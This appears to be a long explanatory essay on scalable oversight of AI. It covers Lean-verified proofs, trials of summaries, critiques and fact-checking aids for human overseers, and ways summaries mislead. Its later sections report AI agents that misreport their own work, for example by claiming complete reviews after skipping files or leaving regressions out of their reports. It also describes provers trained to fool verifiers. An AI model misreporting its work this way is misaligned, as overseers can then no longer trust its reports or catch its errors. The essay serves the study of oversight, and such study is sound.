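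The experiment shows that writing for a weak model can also help hurried people. But the researchers trained both models using the known right answer to every problem, and an overseer most needs help when nobody knows the answer. The solutions were also short, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same training would make a report of several hundred pages easier to judge.

### From the four-colour theorem to 722 manuscripts

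For half a century, mathematicians have relied on proofs too long to read. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer work through them. Some mathematicians were uneasy about a proof that nobody could check by hand. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version in Coq, a program that, like Lean, checks proofs, so doubters no longer had to trust the original programs.

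A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which *a*² + *b*² = *c*². In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue without giving all three members of any triple the same colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. A short program can check a colouring that works by testing every triple. Proving that none works up to 7,825 meant ruling out every possible colouring, and the proof took up 200 terabytes. One person would need about a million working years to read that much ordinary text, so a separate program checked the proof.

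Both times, people devised the argument and left the many cases to the computer. AI systems now find the arguments too. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page document, each with a proof that a machine can check, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Two months later, it released 722 manuscripts. These fall into 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given to an unreleased model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

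OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need about 14 years to get through them all. Lean could do much of that work, but only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

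### What mathematicians made of the manuscripts

The first errors surfaced within a day of release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

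Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without a Lean version. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, because a list of successes alone gives readers little idea of how often or where the model fails.

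Many of the manuscripts were hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI rubbish and told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and, as a journal editor, would have put it "straight into the bin". Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder about the papers he looked at and thought they cited other people's work better than before. OpenAI had people edit one write-up for readability and has promised better exposition in future releases.

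Others were delighted. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, told *Scientific American* that the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. But Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields medallists had already signed an open letter warning that the companies' race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. After the release, the Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

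Some of the distrust concerns results that outsiders can't check at all. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory used throughout particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

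### Checking that the theorem is the right one

Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether the statement says what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. One way to write it formally is:

for every *n* there is a *p* such that *p* > *n*, and *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime.

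Suppose the author leaves out "*p* > *n*". The statement then means only that some such pair exists, and the primes 3 and 5 prove it. Lean would accept that proof, and the file could still be titled "Twin prime conjecture". The proof has no error, so only someone who read the statement and knew the conjecture would notice that the problem was still open.

The largest test of this kind of checking so far came in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after checking four things:

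1. **The statement.** It was already in Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics for Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. **The proof.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

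People had to judge the meaning of only the statement, and Mathlib's version is a few lines long. But the Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case, because experts had agreed on the wording before anyone had a proof. A result about newly invented objects needs new definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. The revised OpenAI manuscripts show that faulty statements and hypotheses occur in practice.

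### When the paper and the proof differ

AI companies often publish a readable paper beside the Lean code, and readers may assume that the code vouches for the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why it may not. One of their examples is the claim that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, because *p*(*x*) equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead. At *x* = 0 this gives −1, while the correct value is 1. When they asked the model to turn the proof into Lean, it used the right factors and Lean accepted the result. A user who learned only that the code had compiled might conclude that the original proof was sound.

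They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one place, the paper claims to control the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5. The Lean result is weaker, so it does not confirm the paper's claim.

Bastounis and colleagues do not say the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The main theorem therefore seems safe, but anyone using an intermediate step from the paper has to check it in the ordinary way. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This claim is about the worst case, so a particular paper may still be translated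 correctly.

### The case for not reading at all

If a machine can check the work, people may not need to read it. A proof checker applies the same rules to every one of 17 million lines. Human readers are poor checkers by comparison, and participants in the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues left most of the hidden faults unfixed. Two of the checkers for the Riemann proof also come with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints the statement that explains this.

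People also rely on much that they never read. Programmers seldom look at the machine code their compiler produces, because they trust the compiler. Overseers who accepted only certified work could spend their limited reading time on specifications, which need not grow as fast as the output. Requiring that people be able to follow everything could make the work less accurate if the legibility tax applies to harder tasks. Kirchner and colleagues write that correctness matters more than understanding, especially when the stakes are high.

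An unread proof can also be useful immediately. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof of it would make all of them unconditional. *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's summary of a *Financial Times* article, reports that the number theorist Dongryul Kim said OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, had simplified his own work, although he doubted that anyone understood it. The summary adds that nobody had yet verified the proof, so his use of it depends on the proof being correct.

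This case is convincing for a theorem whose statement experts have agreed on, but much weaker for most of what overseers judge, because a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify. Suppose an overseer asks for a program that sorts lists, together with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that condition. The overseer can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, but the program could still send a copy of every list to a stranger.

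Some properties are hard to specify formally. Nobody has formally defined deceiving a colleague or describing an experiment fairly, so Lean can't certify an agent's work for either. A trained verifier like the one in the prover-verifier game can score such work, but its approval is much weaker evidence than a proof. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers purely to attack their verifiers, the smaller verifiers remained vulnerable for several rounds.

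Checkers also miss some qualities that matter to mathematicians. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's August release used other people's recent ideas without properly citing them. Lean can't detect that, because borrowing an argument doesn't make it invalid.

### Proofs that nobody understands

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" that someone had solved the Riemann hypothesis but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He noted that no person yet fully understood it. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge himself says in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he presented a complete argument before he had mastered much of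 the mathematics around it.

Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, told the *Financial Times* that mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as that it is true, and that their task has always been to build structures and understand them. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* describes a related practical worry that mathematicians may be unable to build on results if they can't see how the model reached them. Kevin Buzzard, also at Imperial and a leading user of Lean, said in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

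People may come to understand a proof after it has been verified. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft explanation of the Riemann proof's methods by 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Alpöge hopes to simplify the argument, and OpenAI plans to pay for workshops on major results produced by AI. When a proof has been verified, the people explaining it can concentrate on its ideas without worrying that a hidden mistake will make their work worthless.

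The delay matters more for an overseer who has to decide how far to trust the system that wrote the proof. The certificate settles whether the theorem is true, but it is little evidence of how the same system will behave on a task that has no certificate.

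## Whether summaries and other aids lead people to better judgements

Formal proofs cover only a small part of what overseers have to judge. For the rest, overseers rely on aids such as summaries, critiques, explanations and timelines. An aid can save time without making people better at telling good work from bad. Researchers can test whether it improves judgement by comparing how well people with and without the aid judge questions with known answers.

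### Summaries of 48 invented languages

Suppose AI agents have produced 10,000 pieces of safety research, and someone has to use them to decide whether to release the next model. A language model could read everything and write a short summary for that person. In 2026, researchers tested a much simpler version of this arrangement using invented languages, with a small language model in place of the human overseer.

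Each of the 48 languages had a few general rules, such as a word order and a plural ending, and some rarer exceptions. In one, the object comes first, then the subject, then the verb, so *ragatut buzeruha dofahugep* (stone, cat, hear) means "cat hears stone". Plural nouns end in *-sino*, and an object that is an animal takes the prefix *donu-*.

The test had four steps:

1. A strong model (Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5) received a glossary and 100 translated phrases, and had to work out the grammar.
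2. It wrote a summary of the rules within a fixed limit, such as 150 tokens (about 100 words).
3. A weak model, Gemma-3-12B, used the glossary and the summary to translate 40 new phrases.
4. In a separate test, the weak model judged whether proposed translations were right. The wrong ones used the correct words but broke one grammar rule.

| What Gemma had besides the glossary | Phrases translated correctly |
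|---|---|
| Opus's best summary (150 tokens) | 43% |
| All 100 examples | 40% |
| Both | 50% |

The difference between 43% and 40% is within the margin of error, so the summary helped about as much as all the examples. Adding it to the examples improved Gemma's accuracy in 39 of the 48 languages, presumably because it stated rules that Gemma had failed to work out alone. The summary also helped more than the complete rulebook the researchers had used to create each language. It still helped more when they cut the rulebook down to the rules Opus had included, so the advantage came from clearer wording and not from leaving out exceptions. Neither a summary of the wrong language nor one that Gemma wrote itself helped more than the glossary alone.

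Models that did the task well did not always summarise well. Given all the examples, Opus translated 99% of phrases correctly and Sonnet 93%, but Sonnet's best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples did. For the language above, Opus stated every rule correctly, while Sonnet got the word order wrong and mistook *donu-* for a singular marker. An AI system that does good research could likewise be poor at explaining it.

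Gemma translated most accurately with Opus's summaries when they were 150 tokens long. Its accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points with longer ones, probably because they stated the same rules in more words. But Gemma's accuracy at judging translations rose with summary length and levelled off at around 300 tokens. It reached 77%, which was higher than with the 100 examples or the rulebook.

A still weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, could not use the summaries to translate at all. But with Opus's 150-token summary it judged 64% of translations correctly, compared with 51% when it had only the glossary. This is encouraging for oversight, because an overseer may have to check work it can't do itself.

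These scores are less impressive than they look, since guessing gives 50%. If a reader knows the answer in a share *k* of cases and guesses in the rest, then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2.

An accuracy of 77% corresponds to a *k* of 54%, and 64% to a *k* of only 28%.

### When half the examples are wrong

A large body of research will contain mistakes, so the researchers also gave some of the 100 examples a random wrong word order. As the share of bad examples grew, the summaries contained fewer correct rules. Opus's summaries often no longer gave a definite word order, while Sonnet's still gave one even when half the examples were wrong.

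Opus's caution was useful but could still mislead. When half the examples for the language above were corrupted, Opus wrote in its summary that subject, object and verb could come in any order, and that *donu-* marked the object. This helps a translator, but it presents a conflict in the evidence as a fact about the language, so an overseer who read it would not learn that half the data were bad.

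In another test, the researchers told Opus what Gemma supposedly believed about a rule. Opus adapted its summary to correct a false belief in 44 of the 48 languages, but when told that Gemma already knew the rule, it left the rule out in only two. Leaving out known rules more often would have made room for rules that Gemma didn't know.

The experiment doesn't show how people would use such summaries. They might understand them better than Gemma did, but they also skim, get tired and trust confident writing. The languages were easy to summarise because a few rules governed most phrases. An incident investigator, however, may be looking for a single event. The researchers also assumed that the summariser was not trying to deceive its reader, and they note that errors in real research are likely to be related rather than random.

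### People working with an unreliable assistant

Anthropic's 2022 paper on scalable oversight describes an early test with people. The test used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is better at a task than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and the researchers use the experts' answers only to see how well the participants did.

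Some participants answered specialised exam questions. Others had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Both groups could chat with a language model that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
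| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did without it, partly because they checked its answers. For the stories, they asked it for quotations or searched for keywords taken from its answers. For the exams, they restarted the conversation and asked about each possible answer separately, to see whether the model's responses contradicted each other.

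The results come from only four people per task. Anthropic excluded a fifth person from each group because that person had outscored the model without help. The exclusion suited the design but made it harder to see cases where the model didn't help. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, so they could find out which methods worked, while an overseer usually doesn't get that feedback.

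Average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above the participants' accuracy. Overconfidence was worse among the most confident answers. On 84 exam questions, the four participants' combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. An overseer would have seen no reason to check the other 16 or so any further. The researchers also saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to challenge them.

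### Critiques written by a model

A critique points out a possible fault and leaves the person to decide whether it is real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had people look for faults in short summaries of a text, with or without eight suggestions from a model. One faulty summary described a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the story took place in a video game.

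People given a model's suggestions found about 50% more faults. But they might have accepted whatever the model suggested, so the researchers also asked people to write misleading summaries with a flaw the writers knew about. Participants found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, and 73% of those made without.

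If the share of valid criticisms stays steady while the total grows, the number of invalid ones grows too. Participants made 0.62 valid criticisms per summary without help and 0.96 with it. At the shares above, invalid criticisms would have risen from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The increase may be acceptable if an overseer can check each criticism, but not if the overseer only counts them.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then trained a model called CriticGPT to find such bugs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than experienced contractors, who typically spent 50 minutes on a review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

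Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors thus mainly removed false alarms. They probably missed some, since their reviews still contained more than those of contractors working alone.

The researchers also ran a simpler version of the critic on ChatGPT training data that a person had already rated "flawless". This version wrote one critique instead of choosing the best of several. When it claimed to have found a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed that there was a serious one 24% of the time. Second reviewers who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This difference may overstate how much the critiques helped people find faults, because the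 24% figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, which probably contained more faults to begin with, and some reviewers may have been persuaded by a wrong critique.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) adds another layer, in which people criticise a model's critiques. In one test on maths questions from China's university entrance exam, the model's answers were right 46% of the time. People reached 53% when they criticised its answers and 56% when they criticised its critiques. The two human scores match 68 and 72 correct out of 128, so the extra layer may have added only four correct answers.

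### Evidence without a verdict

In the most detailed recent trial, from Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, chose quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups, then separated the cases where the verdict was right from those where it was wrong.

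They concentrated on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. It was right about only 60.5% of these, and unaided people did better.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

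The full report helped most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, so anyone looking only at average accuracy might have concluded that people ignored the report. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the report was right, without doing measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing two reports that argued for opposite verdicts made no clear difference in either case.

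Jain and colleagues then combined people and the AI fact-checker by accepting its verdict when it was confident and using a majority vote of people on the 280 uncertain sentences. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Adding unaided people raised this to 89.3%, and adding people with search results and quotations instead raised it to 91.3%.

This saves a great deal of human time, since people see only 15% of the sentences, but it also hides the fact-checker's confident mistakes from them. The fact-checker was wrong about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people saw. The other 125 make up about three quarters of the errors that remained in the best combination.

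The benefit also disappeared over time. When the same pool of people took part in a later round, their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably because they had more practice. Search results and quotations no longer helped, and the full report with its verdict and confidence score made people significantly worse at judging the uncertain sentences. A company that tested an aid only once, on new reviewers, could therefore keep using it after it had become harmful.

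### An explanation that defends a wrong answer

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared two aids with the full text. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the whole article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third an explanation written by a language model.

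Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and their confidence was almost identical. But the paper also reports how often people accepted an answer, and the two figures together show which mistakes they made. If *a* is the share of right answers that people accepted and *b* the share of wrong answers that they rejected, then

accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*, and acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*).

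Solving for *a* and *b* gives the last two columns of the table, which are approximate.

| What people had | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 86% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 84% | 81% |
| Explanation | 25 | 81% | 98% | 40% |

The explanation made people much faster and led them to accept nearly every answer. People who had it missed about 60% of the errors, compared with 26% for those who had the article. People with the three paragraphs caught at least as many errors as those with the article, but they rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always include the supporting sentence.

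The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told the language model to justify whatever answer it received, although it sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway. But they told participants that another AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The result therefore shows what happens when people trust a one-sided explanation, and a model that looked for evidence on both sides might do better. The participants were also members of the public with little reason to care about the answers.

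Whether such an explanation appears to help depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a share *e* of answers is wrong, replacing the article with the explanation changes accuracy by

(1 − *e*) × 7 − *e* × 33 percentage points,

where 7 points is the gain on right answers and 33 points the loss on wrong ones. The explanation raises average accuracy whenever fewer than about 18% of answers are wrong. At 5% it would raise it by about five points, assuming that people behaved in the same way, and yet they would still miss more than twice as many errors. An overseer who is looking for rare failures could thus adopt an aid because it improved the average, and become worse at the actual job.

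### Clearer views of an agent's work

How much people benefit from tools that reorganise an agent's transcript depends on the task. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what coding agents had done, where errors occurred and what caused them. They got 95% right with a visual display called VibeTrace and 76% with ordinary logs. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a similar gain, from 80% to 93%, in a test with eight people.

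In both tests, the questions told people what to look for. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies closer to an overseer's job, in which people checked whether an agent that operates a computer had answered a question correctly. With the ordinary trace, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

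A better display may have had little effect there because people brought their own assumptions to the task and changed their minds about what counted as correct. A person can find a step in the record without knowing whether it was right. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites another study, in which the way users supervised such agents affected how often they encountered problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them.

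### How to tell help from persuasion

Part of the case for aids is that, on average, people with help did better in Anthropic's test, found more planted flaws in the test by Saunders and colleagues, and judged uncertain facts better when they saw the evidence. Supporters can also argue that comparing a summary with the full text is often unfair. Nobody can read 70,000 messages in a few days, so the overseer's choice may be between a summary and almost nothing.

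Opponents can reply that an overseer with almost no information may at least recognize that, and delay a decision or refuse approval. An unreliable aid can replace that doubt with confidence. Jain and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and others, which found that people and AI together often do worse than one of them alone.

Both positions can be correct about the same aid, because it can improve most judgements while making people repeat its mistakes. Several features of an experiment help to separate the two effects:

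- **Separate results.** Researchers report accuracy separately for cases where the aid is right and where it is wrong, with an unaided group for comparison.
- **Known faults and sound work.** Planted faults show whether people find real problems, and faultless examples show whether the aid makes them see problems that aren't there.
- **Judgements in stages.** People give an opinion before they see the aid and again afterwards. *First Impressions* (2026) describes a related design for online shopping, which introduces product reviews and an AI summary of them in stages to measure how much each one influences a person.
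- **Repeated tests.** A later round shows whether the aid still helps once people have more practice.

Even a well-designed trial may use errors that are too easy to find. UK AISI warns that training AI agents to satisfy reviewers will tend to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. McAleese and colleagues partly addressed this by asking programmers to insert bugs that their critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Trials for overseers could use errors that both an aid and its readers have already missed.

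Aids are harder to test on large collections. Most of these trials used material that a person could read within an hour, so the researchers could compare aided judgements with careful reading. With a thousand long transcripts, that comparison would take years. Researchers can instead hide a few known events in a large collection, then see whether people who read only the summary make the right decision about them.

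## What summaries leave out or get wrong

Readers who see only a summary can't tell whether it is accurate, because they have nothing to compare it with. A summary can mislead them in four main ways, and a check that catches one kind of error may miss the others.

A summary may contain a false statement. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added four files to a list of six pending tasks and reported that the total had risen to 14, when it was actually ten.

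A summary may also claim more than its source. A clinical trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The language model Llama 3.3 70B turned this into a general claim that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.

A summary can be true and still omit something rare but important. *Gavel* (2026) tested summaries of long legal cases and found that models did worst on rare items such as settlement terms, which appeared in 8 of 100 cases. Those terms may matter most to a reader who wants to know how a case ended.

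Finally, a summariser with a stake in the verdict may slant its account. In *AgentSWE* (2026), models had to improve an AI agent and report on the result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's report left out four regressions (results that had got worse) that the model itself had recorded.

### Conclusions broader than the research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, the newest of which were DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading journals, and the rest were of 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

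- described a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective", instead of the people studied
- put a past result into the present tense
- turned a finding into a recommendation

The table shows the share of texts with a broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and some of the newer models.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
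| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model tested this way except the Claude models, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who had summarised the same 100 articles for a medical newsletter. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles' own. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts, but the difference in the share of summaries is smaller than that. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, their odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. The models' odds would then be 2.08, which corresponds to 68% of summaries, a little over twice the experts' share.

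Many of the changes were small. For example, a summary counted as drawing a broad conclusion if it said that coffee "does not" increase a certain kind of irregular heartbeat when the study found that it "did not". Newer models have also replaced all ten models, so these figures don't show how often current ones overgeneralise.

Current models make a related mistake when they overstate how much earlier papers cover a new question. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had studied them before. The models could search for earlier papers but could not find the papers that answered the questions. When they described an earlier paper as covering all or nearly all of a question, they were wrong in 34 of 43 cases. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be open when it had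 to answer yes or no, but plainly said they were open in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones made better judgements but had larger gaps between their judgements and their ordinary answers.

### Errors and omissions in long documents

Error rates depend heavily on the task. For *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 statements that a language model had written about the contributions of 50 scientific papers. They found that the papers fully supported 91.7% of the statements and partly supported the rest. This is a favourable case because scientific papers usually state their contributions clearly.

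Models do much worse when they have to recognise that something is missing. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (March 2026) tested models with questions that the document couldn't answer. With documents of 32,000 tokens, 17 of 35 models made up answers to more than a quarter of these questions, even at their best settings. Only seven made up answers less than 10% of the time, and the best model did so 1.2% of the time. Most models got worse as the documents got longer. The study tested question answering rather than summarising, but Han and colleagues found the same weakness in answers based on GraphRAG's high-level summaries.

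Omissions are harder to measure because they leave no sentence to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. Their method replaces one fact in the source with a similar one, such as a different quantity, and measures how much this lowers the likelihood a language model assigns to the existing summary. If the likelihood hardly changes, the summary probably doesn't depend on that fact. But someone has to choose which fact to replace first, and the result also depends on the summary's wording.

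*OmitEHR* (2026) describes a way to find omissions in summaries of hospital records without first choosing a fact to look for. A program learns from past summaries how likely clinicians are to include each sentence of a patient's notes, then checks whether the machine's summary covers the sentences they would probably include. Such a program may still miss a kind of problem that the past summaries never mentioned.

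Some omissions are deliberate, such as the small clusters Clio drops to protect privacy. In other cases, such as the simplified drawings of attribution graphs, nobody has measured how much information is lost.

### What agents report about their own work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files. The five tasks included a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs, and each collection was small enough for the models to take in at once. They compared every report with the agent's transcript, and counted a file as opened if the agent had received even one line found only in that file.

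| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 19% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

If none of the complete reviews wrongly admitted a gap, a reader who trusts every report that doesn't admit one would trust 988 reports, of which 622 (63%) would be misleading.

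Smyth and colleagues had planted faults in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of these faults, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted gaps missed 77%, but their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete. Agents opened more files when they had to delegate work to helper agents, but they were no more honest about the reviews that remained incomplete. More capable models were no more honest either.

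The researchers made these tasks demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to all agent work. Yang and colleagues studied ordinary software projects and found that 162 of 435 reports, or 37%, contained at least one unfaithful claim. Their sample came from developers who had agreed to publish their sessions, so it may not represent companies' private projects.

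In a separate set of 339 false or unsupported claims, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. The agents making these claims had often done real work. One agent merged the changes it was supposed to, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. The tests were evidence that the code worked, but not that the agent had delivered it to the right place.

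Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In all nine unsupported reports in *AgentSWE*, the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records, but with so few reports, the true error rate for such admissions could be as high as 13%.

Training may explain this pattern. If graders reward reports that look successful without checking the work, models learn to write such reports. An agent's "interest" in the verdict may therefore be only a habit that training rewarded, not a plan to deceive. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed a similar cause for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI then rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete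 reviews.

### How losses build up across layers

If each level of a layered summary keeps a given fact with probability *s*, the fact reaches the top of *L* levels with probability

*s*ᴸ.

With three levels and *s* = 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, so more than a quarter of such facts disappear. To keep 95% of them, each level would have to keep about 98.3%.

The formula assumes that the levels fail independently and that *s* is the same at each. In practice, *s* also differs between facts. If a common theme survives each level with probability 0.98 and a rare event with probability 0.6, their chances of reaching the top are 94% and 22%. A fact that appears in many passages also has more chances to survive than an event that one agent mentioned once.

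False statements can build up too, as they did in the summaries of novels. When models summarised papers at several lengths in *SciZoom*, at most 0.4% of the comparisons between lengths showed a contradiction, which is somewhat reassuring. But a shorter summary that drops a fact doesn't contradict the longer one, so this result isn't evidence about omissions.

Errors can also spread from one piece of work to the next. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent resuming a long task relies on earlier reports and may never recheck them. The wrong total from the miscounted task list was already in the project's permanent records when the user questioned it.

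### What each safeguard can catch

| Safeguard | Can catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Links from claims to sources | False and overly broad claims | Omissions |
| Random spot checks of claims | Common errors | Rare errors and omissions |
| A second summariser | Errors and omissions that the two don't share | Blind spots they have in common |
| Stated uncertainty | Gaps the summariser recognises | Confident mistakes |
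| Separate searches for rare events | Omissions of a known kind | Events nobody thought of |

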